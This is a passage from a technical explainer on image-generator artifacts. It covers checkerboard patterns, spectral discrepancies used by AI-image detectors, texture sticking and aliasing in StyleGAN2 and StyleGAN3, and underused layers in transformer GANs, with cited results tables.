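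A network could learn weights that balance the uneven overlap, such as ½, 1, ½ for a kernel of size three. Odena and colleagues argue that this is hard in practice, because many channels interact and requiring balanced weights rules out many useful filters. They found that models with even overlap still produce checkerboards, though milder ones. They attribute the stronger checkerboards in bright colours to the kernel's larger contribution there. Each layer adds a learned constant to its output, which can supply the average colour, so the kernel has to contribute more the further a colour is from that average.

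### Resizing first, then convolving

The fix is to enlarge the grid first, for example by copying each number as Progressive GAN does, and then apply an ordinary convolution. A transposed convolution does both at once. Copying turns the flat input 5, 5, 5 into six fives. Away from the edges, a convolution of equal numbers gives equal numbers whatever its weights, so a flat input can't produce stripes there.

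Odena and colleagues compared three versions of a GAN. With transposed convolutions in the last two layers, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. With a transposed convolution in only the last layer, the four-pixel pattern disappeared, and with resizing throughout, both patterns did. Untrained generators with random weights showed the same differences, so the pattern exists before training, although training may fail to remove it. The evidence is example images, but a pattern with a predicted spacing is much easier to recognize than a general improvement in quality. Switching to resizing also removed the checkerboards from networks that redraw photographs in an artistic style, so the problem is not specific to GANs.

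The repair doesn't prevent patterns that come from the discriminator. The backward pass through a convolution is a transposed convolution, so a discriminator with stride-2 convolutions can produce checkerboard gradients for the generator. Some pixels then receive a much stronger training signal than their neighbours for no good reason. When Odena and colleagues used a generator with no bias for or against checkerboards, a discriminator with stride 2 in its first layer led to strong two-pixel patterns, while one with an ordinary first layer led to very mild ones.

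The resizing method also matters. The team got the best results with copying and had trouble with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. They suggest that bilinear interpolation may suppress fine detail too strongly, or that their training settings suited copying better.

### The frequency spectrum of an image

A checkerboard is easy to describe by its frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each pattern, which gives the image's frequency spectrum. Wide stripes have low frequencies and make up gradual shading and large shapes, while narrow stripes have high frequencies and make up edges, hair and grain. A checkerboard that repeats every two pixels appears at the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, where light and dark alternate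 at every pixel.

To compare many images, researchers usually reduce the two-dimensional spectrum to a curve by adding up the power in all directions at each frequency $\omega$:

$$AI(\omega) = \int_0^{2\pi} \left|\mathcal{F}(I)(\omega\cos\phi,\ \omega\sin\phi)\right|^2 d\phi$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(I)$ is the Fourier transform of image $I$ and $\phi$ is the direction. In photographs this curve falls steadily towards the high frequencies. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) studied several models, including Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, and found that the curve for generated images stays roughly constant at the highest frequencies.

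### Why the high frequencies are wrong

Upsampling, the step that enlarges the grid, is an obvious suspect. A transposed convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to inserting a zero after every number and then applying an ordinary convolution. Inserting zeros turns 5, 5, 5, 5 into 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which is a constant 2.5 plus a wave that alternates between +2.5 and −2.5. The flat signal has gained an equally strong copy at the highest frequency. This holds for every frequency in a signal of $N$ numbers, because the enlarged signal has the spectrum

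$$\hat{a}^{\text{up}}_{k+N} = \hat{a}^{\text{up}}_k$$

so the original spectrum appears twice. Such copies are a kind of aliasing, which can also make detail stick to pixel positions. The convolution that follows has to filter them out.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, argue that the usual 3-by-3 filters are too small to correct the frequency errors that upsampling introduces. They trained a simple network to halve the size of an image and then restore it, using pixel-by-pixel error as the loss. Transposed convolution added a lot of high-frequency content, while interpolation left too little. When they added a penalty for a wrong spectrum, neither one nor three 3-by-3 layers could correct the errors, but three 5-by-5 layers greatly reduced them.

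Durall and colleagues then examined four GANs that use transposed convolutions to generate celebrity faces, and found distorted spectra in all four. A simple classifier given only each image's curve separated real from generated faces with 100 percent accuracy. To correct the spectra, they added the penalty to the generator's loss and put three 5-by-5 layers after the last upsampling step. The curves then closely followed those of real images, and training became more stable.

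#### Changing only the last step

Durall and colleagues had changed the loss and the layers together. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, kept the same loss and changed only the last upsampling step. They reasoned that only this step should matter, because the grids in earlier layers are too coarse to hold the highest frequencies of the final image.

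Three GANs with the same architecture but different losses (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) were trained on 128 by 128 pixel images of faces. Each was tested with three ways of enlarging the grid (inserting zeros, copying values and bilinear interpolation), combined with different filter sizes and numbers of layers. The frequency spectrum was wrong in every run that inserted zeros, whatever the filters. It was about right in 22 of the 24 runs that used copying or bilinear interpolation.

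They also trained a detector like that of Dzanic and colleagues on images from the original version of each GAN, then tried it on images from the modified versions. For the runs with a single 5-by-5 convolution at the end, the results were:

| GAN | Last upsampling step | Generated images detected | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Inserting zeros | 84.8% | 69.1 |
| DCGAN | Copying | 0.1% | 87.5 |
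| DCGAN | Bilinear interpolation | 0% | 84.7 |
| LSGAN | Inserting zeros | 88.2% | 60.3 |
| LSGAN | Copying | 0.3% | 70.7 |
| LSGAN | Bilinear interpolation | 0.1% | 78.7 |
| WGAN-GP | Inserting zeros | 99.8% | 47.7 |
| WGAN-GP | Copying | 0.1% | 48.7 |
| WGAN-GP | Bilinear interpolation | 0.2% | 52.2 |

The detection rates are striking for such a small change, but zero insertion had the best (lowest) FID in all three groups here and in 11 of the 12 groups in the whole experiment. Anyone choosing between these generators by FID would therefore usually have picked the one with the wrong frequencies.

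Chandrasegaran and colleagues also found that the code released by Durall and colleagues had switched the last upsampling step to copying. In that code, the spectral penalty provided no gradient of its own and only rescaled the generator's loss. The new upsampling step and the larger filters may therefore have produced most of the effect credited to the penalty. Chandrasegaran and colleagues report that these changes are sufficient without the penalty, although DCGAN with this combination was an exception in their own runs.

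The two papers seem to disagree about interpolation, whose output lacked high frequencies in one and matched real images in the other. The difference in training loss may explain this. A pixel-by-pixel error penalizes blur only lightly, because a blurry output is rarely far off at any one pixel, whereas a discriminator can reject an image for being blurry.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues looked for counterexamples to the belief that convolutional generators can't produce a correct spectrum, and found many. They don't claim that changing the last step always works. In StarGAN, which alters existing photographs, bilinear interpolation corrected the spectrum but copying did not, and they don't explain why.

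#### Testing the two networks separately

StyleGAN2 is a harder case because its images have too much power at the highest frequencies even though it uses bilinear upsampling. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz and colleagues (2021) therefore examined the generator and the discriminator separately to tell which one caused an error.

They found that each upsampling method biases the generator towards a different kind of spectrum. But with a suitable loss, the generator could compensate for the checkerboard pattern that upsampling introduces. Upsampling alone therefore can't explain why the errors remain after GAN training, where the loss comes from the discriminator.

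The discriminator had difficulty with faint frequencies rather than with high frequencies as such. In photographs, high frequencies are usually faint because power falls as frequency rises, so the discriminator puts little pressure on the generator to correct the finest detail. Schwarz and colleagues also found that downsampling inside the discriminator can degrade its training signal, which fits the checkerboard gradients that Odena and colleagues observed.

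If this is right, giving the discriminator the spectrum directly should help. The team tested this and other published remedies, but none removed the errors completely.

The three studies are more compatible than their titles suggest, because upsampling determines which frequencies a generator produces by default and the discriminator determines how much training corrects them. Chandrasegaran and colleagues improved the default frequencies, so their GANs needed less correction. This doesn't explain why bilinear upsampling was enough for their small GANs but not for StyleGAN2, and the networks differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show why.

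### Traces in current generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models, but many end with a decoder that enlarges a compressed representation into pixels, which could leave similar traces. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) found regular peaks in the average spectra of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. They built a detector that only averages the spectrum at points on a regular grid, and set it to wrongly flag 5 percent of real images. It flagged every image from Flux 1.1 Pro and Midjourney and 98.5 percent of those from DALL-E 3, but only 30.4 percent of those from Starry AI.

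By contrast, *From Detection to Localization* (2026) describes the peaks as prominent in Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2 but weak or absent in diffusion models, including DALL-E and Midjourney. Measurement methods probably explain some of this disagreement. Mandelli and colleagues used uncompressed images, removed most of the visible content before computing the spectra, and averaged over many images, all of which helps reveal faint peaks.

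There is good evidence that the decoder leaves a trace. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that passing real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any diffusion, reproduced 97.3 percent of the shift found in the background of edited images. The experiment doesn't isolate the decoder's upsampling from its other layers. For music generators built from transposed convolutions, *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) reports that the architecture alone determines where the peaks occur, whatever the training data.

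Detectors don't necessarily use these peaks. Mandelli and colleagues erased them from generated images and reran five neural detectors that had worked well before. Erasing the peaks that repeat every 16 pixels lowered one detector's detection rate by 51 percent on average and another's by 26 percent. The other three lost at most 9 percent. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) found in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* that the more robust detectors rely mainly on low and middle frequencies, which survive resizing and compression better. One such detector, trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, was also almost perfect at detecting images from PixelDiT, a diffusion model with no separate decoder.

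Detectors that look for upsampling traces can perform poorly on images from newer generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector, NPR, which looks for dependencies between neighbouring pixels, on images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. With its published weights, NPR was 51.8 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Retraining on the new images raised its accuracy to 70.5 percent. *EviDet* (2026) attributes NPR's weakness to its fixed 2-by-2 pattern, which fits less well when generators change their upsampling or refine the image more afterwards. However, Ding and colleagues had saved all their images as JPEGs, and this compression can hide upsampling traces and adds a regular 8-by-8 pattern. The low scores therefore don't show that the traces were missing from the original images.

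## Detail that sticks to pixel positions

A user can animate a generated face by changing the latent code in small steps and playing the resulting images as a video. In such videos from the first StyleGAN, the teeth stay aligned with the camera as the head turns, and teeth or eyes sometimes stay in place and then jump. In StyleGAN2, hair, fur and skin texture tend to stay at the same pixels while the face moves underneath. Researchers call this defect texture sticking.

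This sticking is not visible in still images, because every frame can pass for a photograph. FID doesn't detect it either, because it never compares two pictures of the same head in different positions. Perceptual path length does compare neighbouring images, but its score improves when they differ less, so hair that stays at the same pixels could even improve the score.

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, the StyleGAN3 paper, shows sticking in two ways. The first is to average many images generated from nearby latent codes. Details that move with the animal's head should blur, but in StyleGAN2 much of the fur stays sharp. The second is to take the same short column of pixels from every frame of a video and place the columns side by side. Hairs that move appear as wavy lines, and hairs that stick to pixel positions appear as horizontal streaks.

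### The first suspect: progressive growing

In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues blamed detail that sticks to pixel positions on progressive growing, which StyleGAN had inherited from Progressive GAN. In progressive growing, each resolution is the output for a time. While the 64-by-64 layers produce the final image, training pushes them towards the sharpest detail that a 64-by-64 grid can hold. Later these layers become an intermediate step that should supply only coarser shapes, but they keep the excess fine detail. This detail cannot move smoothly across the grid, so it settles in preferred positions.

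Karras and colleagues replaced progressive growing with a network that has all its layers from the start of training. Its generator produces a colour image at every resolution and adds these images together, which also lets researchers measure how much each resolution contributes. Its discriminator has residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. FID fell from 4.34 to 3.31 on faces and from 3.43 to 3.19 on cars.

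This gain can't be attributed to removing growing, because the architecture changed at the same time. The same paper also reports results for the original architecture trained without growing. On faces the FID was 4.32, almost the same as with growing, and perceptual path length rose from 122.5 to 265. On cars the FID rose to 3.75. Replacing only the discriminator with the residual one then lowered the FID on faces to 3.58, so most of the gain seems to come from the discriminator. None of these scores measures sticking, which the paper illustrates with example images and videos.

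### How position leaks in through the borders

Sticking persisted in StyleGAN2, so progressive growing could not be the whole cause. The StyleGAN3 paper starts from the observation that when a head moves, the nose moves with it, and the pores move with the nose. In a generator that worked this way, fine detail would get its position only from coarser features. Detail can stay at fixed pixels only if the later layers have some other information about position in the image. The paper identifies the image borders, the noise inputs and aliasing as unintended sources of this information.

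The noise inputs are the simplest case. Each is a grid of random numbers fixed to pixel positions, so if the noise determines where a hair goes, the hair stays there when the head moves.

The borders matter because a 3-by-3 convolution at the edge of a grid needs neighbours that don't exist. Most networks fill the gap with zeros. If a row contains only fives and the convolution adds each value to its two neighbours, the result is 15 inside the row and 10 at each end. Each further convolution carries this difference one position inward. In a 4-by-4 grid, 12 of the 16 positions already touch the border.

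In *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested how much generators depend on padding for information about position. They replaced StyleGAN2's learned 4-by-4 input with a single repeated number, which removes all position information from the input. The images still had similar structures along their borders. In a StyleGAN2 trained without padding, the same change produced a uniform colour or pattern across the whole image.

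Xu and colleagues also measured how removing padding affects generators. StyleGAN2's FID on faces rose from 5.68 to 6.13, a small change given how much FID varies within a training run. Progressive GAN's output got much worse: its sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares small patches of generated and real images, rose from 4.1 to 8.5, and the model no longer produced well-formed faces. When they supplied position explicitly, by adding a pattern of sine waves to the first feature map, the distance fell to 5.7.

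A generator of aligned faces evidently benefits from information about position. Detail sticks when this information reaches every layer and stays tied to the pixel grid. StyleGAN3 therefore supplies position only at the input, as a set of waves that can be shifted and rotated. It also computes a 10-pixel margin around each feature map, which keeps the effects of padding out of the visible image.

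### Aliasing in a sampled wave

Aliasing is harder to remove. A grid with $s$ points across the image can carry waves of up to $s/2$ cycles, since each cycle needs a point for its crest and another for its trough. With 8 points the limit is 4 cycles. Sampling a wave of 7 cycles at the points $k/8$ gives

$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 7 \cdot \tfrac{k}{8}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi \cdot \tfrac{k}{8}\right)$$

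Both sides produce the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71, so on this grid the 7-cycle wave is indistinguishable from a wave of one cycle. If the original wave moves a small distance $d$ to the right, the samples become

$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 7\left(\tfrac{k}{8} - d\right)\right) = \cos\left(2\pi\left(\tfrac{k}{8} + 7d\right)\right)$$

This is the one-cycle wave moved seven times as far to the left. The false wave therefore doesn't move with the object that caused it. The two movements agree only when $d$ is a whole number of grid steps. That is little help in a generator, because one pixel in a 1024-by-1024 image is 1/64 of a step in a 16-by-16 layer.

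Upsampling is one source of aliasing, because its imperfect filters leave the spectral copies that also cause checkerboard artifacts. If the generator enlarges a grid by copying each number, later layers can distinguish even positions from odd ones. This happens at every doubling, so the network can combine these distinctions into exact coordinates, like the digits of a binary number. Smoother filters weaken this position information, but training can amplify it.

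#### Filtering the nonlinearity

The other source is the nonlinearity, the function after each convolution that shrinks negative numbers to a fifth. A convolution only changes the strength and position of waves that are already present, but a nonlinearity creates new ones. This function, $g$, gives a smooth wave a sharp corner at every zero crossing, and a corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies:

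$$g(\cos\theta) \approx 0.25 + 0.60\cos\theta + 0.17\cos 2\theta - 0.03\cos 4\theta + \dots$$

Suppose the incoming wave has 3 cycles, which an 8-point grid can represent. The $\cos 2\theta$ term then has 6 cycles, which is above the grid's limit of 4, so it appears as a false wave of 2 cycles.

To prevent this, StyleGAN3 first interpolates the signal onto a grid of 16 points and applies the nonlinearity there. The limit of this finer grid is 8 cycles, so the 6-cycle wave fits. A low-pass filter then removes everything above 4 cycles, and the network drops every second point to return to 8. The $\cos 4\theta$ term has 12 cycles and still exceeds the finer grid's limit, but it is only a fifth as strong as the 6-cycle wave.

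### Measuring equivariance

A network is equivariant to a movement $t$, such as a shift, if moving the input and then running the network $f$ gives the same result as running it first and moving the output:

$$f(t(z)) = t(f(z))$$

To measure this for shifts, the StyleGAN3 team generated an image and shifted it by a random amount, up to an eighth of its width. They then shifted the generator's input by the same amount, ran the generator again and compared the two results where they overlap. The score, in decibels, is an average over 50,000 such pairs:

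$$\text{EQ-T} = 10\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $I_{\max}$ is the range of pixel values, which is 2 because pixels run from −1 to 1, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two results. At 16 decibels the typical difference is about 16 percent of the range, and at 63 decibels it is about 0.07 percent. EQ-R is the same score for random rotations. The team's videos look good when EQ-T is above about 50 decibels and EQ-R is around 40.

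The team rebuilt StyleGAN2 step by step and trained each version on 256 by 256 pixel photographs of faces in varying positions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, apart from what it replaces:

| Change | FID | EQ-T | EQ-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – | – |
| Input made of waves | 4.79 | 16.23 | 10.81 |
| No noise inputs | 4.54 | 15.81 | 10.84 |
| Simplified generator | 5.21 | 19.47 | 10.41 |
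| Margins and better upsampling filters | 6.02 | 24.62 | 10.97 |
| Filtered nonlinearities | 6.35 | 30.60 | 10.81 |
| Lower filter cutoffs | 4.78 | 43.90 | 10.84 |
| Latent code can shift and rotate the input | 4.64 | 45.20 | 10.61 |
| Filters adapted to each layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.01 | 13.12 |
| Rotation equivariance (StyleGAN3-R) | 4.50 | 66.65 | 40.48 |

The filter cutoffs made a large difference because a real filter weakens frequencies gradually, so a cutoff exactly at the grid's limit lets through frequencies just above it. The team lowered the cutoff in all but the highest-resolution layers, which have to produce crisp detail. They then adapted the filters to each layer, suppressing these frequencies most strongly in the coarsest layers. For rotation, they replaced the 3-by-3 convolutions with 1-by-1 convolutions, which have no preferred direction, and used circular filters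 for most of the downsampling.

Better upsampling and filtered nonlinearities both improved EQ-T but made FID worse, so anyone judging each step by FID would have stopped too early. In the table, removing the noise inputs did nothing for EQ-T, but adding them back to the finished StyleGAN3-T lowered it from 63.01 to 24.46. Removing one source of positional information helps little while others remain. Some of that drop is also a direct effect of the noise, which stays fixed when the input moves.

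A separate test supports the diagnosis of nonlinearities. Without the temporary finer grid, StyleGAN3-R had an EQ-T of 39.96. Doubling the grid raised this to 66.65. Quadrupling it raised EQ-T to 74.21, but training took 2.3 times as long as with doubling. The FIDs were 4.38, 4.50 and 4.57 respectively, so the least equivariant version had the best FID.

EQ-T is also an imperfect measure of sticking. When the team restored StyleGAN2's path length regularizer, which should encourage sticking, EQ-T rose from 63.01 to 68.36 while FID worsened from 4.62 to 5.00. They suspect that the images had become slightly blurrier, which reduces the effect of misplaced detail on EQ-T.

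#### Growing without the aliasing

If aliasing is the main cause, progressive growing should do little harm in a network that suppresses aliasing. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) reintroduced growing in a network built from StyleGAN3 layers. EQ-T was 55 without growing and 48 with it, compared with about 15 for networks with aliasing. Growing therefore has a much smaller effect than aliasing.

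Their method also partly supports the first diagnosis. In 2019, Karras and colleagues suspected that the problem came from excess detail in layers that had once produced the output. At each increase in resolution, the newer method discards the last two layers, which had produced the finest detail of the smaller image, and adds seven new ones. Keeping the old output layers in the middle of the network would introduce aliasing.

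### Coordinates in the feature maps

StyleGAN3 removed most of the sticking with little change in FID. On the 1024 by 1024 pixel version of the same faces, FID was 3.79 for StyleGAN2 with the new input and 3.67 for StyleGAN3-T, while EQ-T rose from 15.89 to 61.69. Training took 42 percent longer for StyleGAN3-T and about twice as long for StyleGAN3-R. In the videos, fur and hair move with the animal or the head.

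All of StyleGAN2's feature maps seem to encode how strong a feature is at each place, while some of StyleGAN3's appear to encode phase instead, meaning how far along its cycle a wave is. A sine and a cosine wave together identify a position within a cycle. "Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks", the StyleGAN3 paper, interprets these maps as a coordinate system the network has learned for attaching detail to surfaces, and finds it somewhat better defined in StyleGAN3-R.

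This is plausible, since a network that can no longer get coordinates from the pixel grid needs some other way to place wrinkles and hairs. But the evidence is a few example maps, with no test of what they do. One test would be to shift the phase in these maps, leave the others unchanged, and check whether the fine detail slides across the face.

In StyleGAN3's videos of aligned faces, the teeth still don't move correctly when the head turns. Its developers suspect the discriminator, which they did not redesign and which may favour front teeth at certain pixels. Equivariance guarantees that the teeth move when the whole input moves, but a turning head comes from a change in the latent code, so the generator can still learn to leave the teeth in place.

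### The cost on varied images

A strictly equivariant generator, which can move its output by a fraction of a pixel, has trouble reproducing jagged edges because they depend on the exact pixel grid. An animal dataset with badly resized photographs caused training problems until the StyleGAN3 team resized the originals properly. Letterbox bars, low-quality JPEGs and retro pixel graphics can cause similar problems. On photographs of beaches, StyleGAN3 had a better FID than StyleGAN2 but seemed to produce fewer kinds of scene layout. The team suspects that, without noise inputs, the generator wastes capacity on producing its own randomness.

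ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is a harder test. Sauer and colleagues got an FID of 53.57 from a plain StyleGAN3 at 128 by 128 pixels. This poor FID can't be blamed on equivariance, because StyleGAN2 also did badly on ImageNet, with an FID of 49.20 at 256 by 256 pixels, and StyleGAN-XL reached 2.30 at that size with StyleGAN3-T layers. Sauer and colleagues concluded that the training strategy had been the main obstacle. They also found that StyleGAN3-R produced kaleidoscope-like patterns, which are better evidence of a drawback specific to rotation equivariance.

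In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) found that StyleGAN3 reduced sticking in edited videos but made editing harder in some ways. Its second latent code mixed attributes more than StyleGAN2's, with a disentanglement score of 0.47 compared with 0.54. The score for the style values of single channels rose from 0.75 to 0.89, so editing through those values avoids much of the problem. Reconstructions of real photographs were slightly worse than with StyleGAN2.

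Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023), some of whom had created StyleGAN3, gave up equivariance in *StyleGAN-T* and returned to StyleGAN2 layers for generating images from text. They argued that successful diffusion and autoregressive models were not equivariant either, that equivariance requires extra computation, and that large image collections typically violate its assumptions. Their new generator lowered the FID from 51.88 to 45.10, but it also added residual layers and stronger text conditioning, so the effect of removing equivariance can't be isolated from this comparison.

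In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues likewise chose plain bilinear resampling "for simplicity". They list FIDs of 3.78 for StyleGAN2, 4.81 for StyleGAN3-T and 3.92 for StyleGAN3-R on 256 by 256 pixel images of faces. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, StyleGAN2 scored 2.42 and StyleGAN3-R 10.83. The CIFAR-10 figures come from different studies, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

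For still images, then, designers have often considered equivariance not worth its drawbacks. Later work has nonetheless applied the diagnosis to other networks. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, where small shifts can also cause inconsistent results, and describes a successor to StyleGAN3's method that uses polynomial nonlinearities. Polynomials limit how high the new frequencies can be. Squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency. *UNet-AF* (2026), a design for image restoration, notes that a rival method, which moves the sampling grid along with the input, makes a network exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts but doesn't help with shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

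## Layers that contribute too little or contradict each other

StyleGAN3's filters stop layers from adding false detail, but a generator can also have layers that add almost nothing. The images may still look good, so these layers are easy to miss, but they waste computation and limit how much a generator gains from extra size. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers found such layers by measuring what each one contributes to the image, then changed the architecture or the training to make better use of them.

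### Sharpened 512-pixel images in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2's generator adds up colour images from all its resolutions, so Karras and colleagues could measure how much each resolution contributes. They computed the standard deviation of the pixel values that each resolution adds for 1,024 random latent codes, then scaled the results to sum to 100 percent.

Early in training, the low resolutions supplied most of the variation, and higher resolutions contributed more later. Karras and colleagues expected the 1024-by-1024 layers to dominate by the end, but those layers never did.

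A small share isn't necessarily a fault, because the finest detail in a photograph is faint. Layers that added only this detail would have a small share even in a perfect generator. The team therefore inspected the generated images and found that they generally lacked some of the pixel-level detail in the training photographs. They looked like 512-by-512 images that the last layers had sharpened.

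Karras and colleagues suspected that the top layers were too small, so they doubled the number of feature maps at every resolution from 64 by 64 upward in both the generator and the discriminator. This made the generator 22 percent larger. The highest resolution then contributed a clearly larger share of the image. On faces, FID fell from 3.31 to 2.84 and recall rose from 0.449 to 0.492. On cars, FID fell from 3.19 to 2.32.

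Enlarging the original StyleGAN lowered its FID on faces only from 4.40 to 3.98, so size alone doesn't explain why StyleGAN2 is better. But that drop of 0.42 is almost as large as the 0.47 drop from enlarging StyleGAN2. Wider layers seem to help either generator, so the drop in FID doesn't show that the 1024-by-1024 layers in particular were limiting StyleGAN2. The change in those layers' share of the output is better evidence, because it occurred where the diagnosis predicted.

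### Idle blocks in a transformer GAN

In a convolutional generator, the early layers have to work on coarse structure because their grids are tiny. Transformer generators don't have this constraint. GAT, which Hyun and colleagues introduced in September 2025, generates a compressed version of the image, a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. A separate decoder turns this grid into 256 by 256 pixels. The generator represents the grid as 256 tokens and passes them through 12 to 28 blocks, depending on the model's size. Each block mixes information between tokens, processes each token separately with a small network, and adds the results to the tokens it received. Every block works on all 256 tokens, so any block could do any part of the generation.

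Hyun and colleagues found three signs that the early blocks did very little. One was that visualizations of the features after each block hardly changed through the early part of the network.

They also replaced one block at a time with the identity, which passes the tokens on unchanged, and measured the LPIPS distance between the original and regenerated versions of 10,000 images. They used a small GAT with twice the usual number of blocks to locate the contributions more precisely. Removing an early block changed the images little, and most of the image depended on later blocks.

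For the third sign, they generated 64 images for each of ImageNet's thousand classes and computed two cosine similarities at every block. One was between the block's input and output, and the other was between the features that different latent codes produced for the same class. Both were often close to 1 in the early blocks, so these blocks barely changed the features or responded to the latent code.

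The ablation alone would be ambiguous, because removing one of two redundant blocks might change little even if both were active. But redundant blocks would still alter their input, and these hardly did. The low sensitivity to the latent code is weaker evidence, because every image starts from the same fixed tokens and the features are bound to be similar at first. The early blocks could also still respond to the class label, which the comparison held constant.

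Hyun and colleagues attribute the idle blocks to the way GANs are trained. A diffusion model has a training target at every step, but a GAN's discriminator usually receives only the finished image. If the last few blocks can produce a convincing image, training does little to make the others contribute. Initialization probably adds to the problem. To keep training stable, the team started the factors that scale each block's contribution near zero, so every block begins close to the identity function, and an idle block may be one that training has barely changed.

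### Noise as a guide for the early blocks

Their remedy gives the early blocks a training signal of their own. They divide the generator into four stages, each of which outputs an image $y_k$. In the largest GAT, with 28 blocks, this happens after every seventh block. They then mix each output with random noise $\eta$ to get a noised version $\tilde{y}_k$:

$$\tilde{y}_k = s_k\,y_k + \eta\,\sqrt{1-s_k^2}$$

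The signal strength $s_k$ is 0.125 for the first stage, then 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the final image stays clean. The discriminator receives all four versions together. It also receives a real image with noise at the same four levels. The discriminator's gradient now reaches every stage directly.

At the first stage, the noise is about eight times as strong as the image, which hides any detail at a single grid position. But averaging over an 8-by-8 area reduces independent noise eightfold, so a pattern covering that area is about as strong as the remaining noise. The discriminator can therefore assess only large-scale structure at this stage, and each later stage reveals finer detail.

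With this guidance, removing an early block changed the image a lot. The effect shrank towards the later blocks, except for a jump at the last one. Both cosine similarities also fell in the early blocks.

Hyun and colleagues compared the training curves of four versions. The version whose signal doubles at each stage had the lowest FID throughout, ahead of one with evenly spaced noise levels and one without intermediate outputs. The fourth version followed the 2020 MSG-GAN design and used resized images instead of noised ones. It did worst, even compared with the version without intermediate outputs.

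The largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels after 60 passes through the training images. StyleGAN-XL scored 2.30, and MeanFlow, a one-step diffusion-type model, scored 3.43. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, which can lower FID more than it improves the images. When FID was computed with a different network, CLIP, GAT's lead over StyleGAN-XL was larger, at 1.86 to 2.62.

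The noise guidance accounts for only part of this result. Hyun and colleagues also trained the discriminator to match the features of DINOv2, a pretrained image network. In a small GAT trained for 20 epochs, this lowered FID (computed on 5,000 images) from 38.99 to 22.08. They also reduced the learning rate for wider networks, which kept training stable as the models grew.

### Stages that contradict each other

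Intermediate outputs are supposed to make a generator work from coarse to fine, with each stage refining the image from the stage before. In May 2026, Hyun and colleagues disputed that supervising these outputs achieves this. They studied the more common approach, in which the discriminator receives resized images and assesses each size separately. Their generator resembles GAT, so its four outputs are all the same size. They shrank the first three to 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 positions and kept the last at 32 by 32.

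They object that many different images are realistic at each size. If the requested class is a spaniel, the first stage could outline one facing left and the second could draw one facing right, and both would count as realistic. The later stages also work from the generator's internal features rather than the earlier image, so nothing forces them to keep what that image showed.

Measuring each stage's share, as Karras and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal this problem, because a stage that undoes earlier work also contributes a lot. Hyun and colleagues therefore used three other measures. With $x_K$ for the final image and $\bar{x}_k$ for the image from stage $k$, enlarged to the same size, they are

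$$\delta_k = \frac{\lVert x_K - \bar{x}_k \rVert}{\lVert x_K \rVert} \qquad R_k = \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_{k+1} - \bar{x}_k \rVert}{\lVert x_K \rVert}$$

$$A_k = \cos\left(\bar{x}_{k+1} - \bar{x}_k,\; x_K - \bar{x}_k\right)$$

The discrepancy $\delta_k$ is the remaining distance to the final image. The rewriting $R_k$ is the size of the change at the next stage. The direction $A_k$ is 1 if this change points straight at the final image and 0 if it is perpendicular to that direction.

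A large change is a bad sign only if it also points the wrong way. Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, with final values (3, 4), and the first stage outputs (3, 0). The discrepancy is 4/5, or 0.8. If the second stage outputs (3, 3), it has added most of what was missing, so its rewriting is 0.6 and its direction is 1. If it outputs (−1, 0), it has made the correct number wrong, so its rewriting is 0.8 and its direction is 0.

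In a 12-block generator, discrepancy and rewriting were often above 0.8, and direction values were low. A blank image has a discrepancy of 1, which means many intermediate images were not much closer to the final image than a blank one.

Some discrepancy is unavoidable because a small image lacks detail. If shrinking removes 64 percent of an image's energy (the sum of its squared values), even a perfect small copy has a discrepancy of 0.8. Comparing real images with their own shrunken copies would give a baseline for each stage. But missing detail can't be the whole explanation, because it should matter less at the finer stages and the discrepancy did not shrink there. Discrepancy and rewriting also tended to rise during training.

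#### The consistency loss

The new model, CAT, keeps the separate assessments and adds a penalty for stages that stray from the final output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k\,\lVert h_k - h_K \rVert^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the output of stage $k$ before resizing, and $K$ is 3 because the four stages are numbered from 0. The weights $w_k$ are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The early stages have lower weights because many different images share the same coarse structure. The generator's loss includes the whole penalty, multiplied by 0.1.

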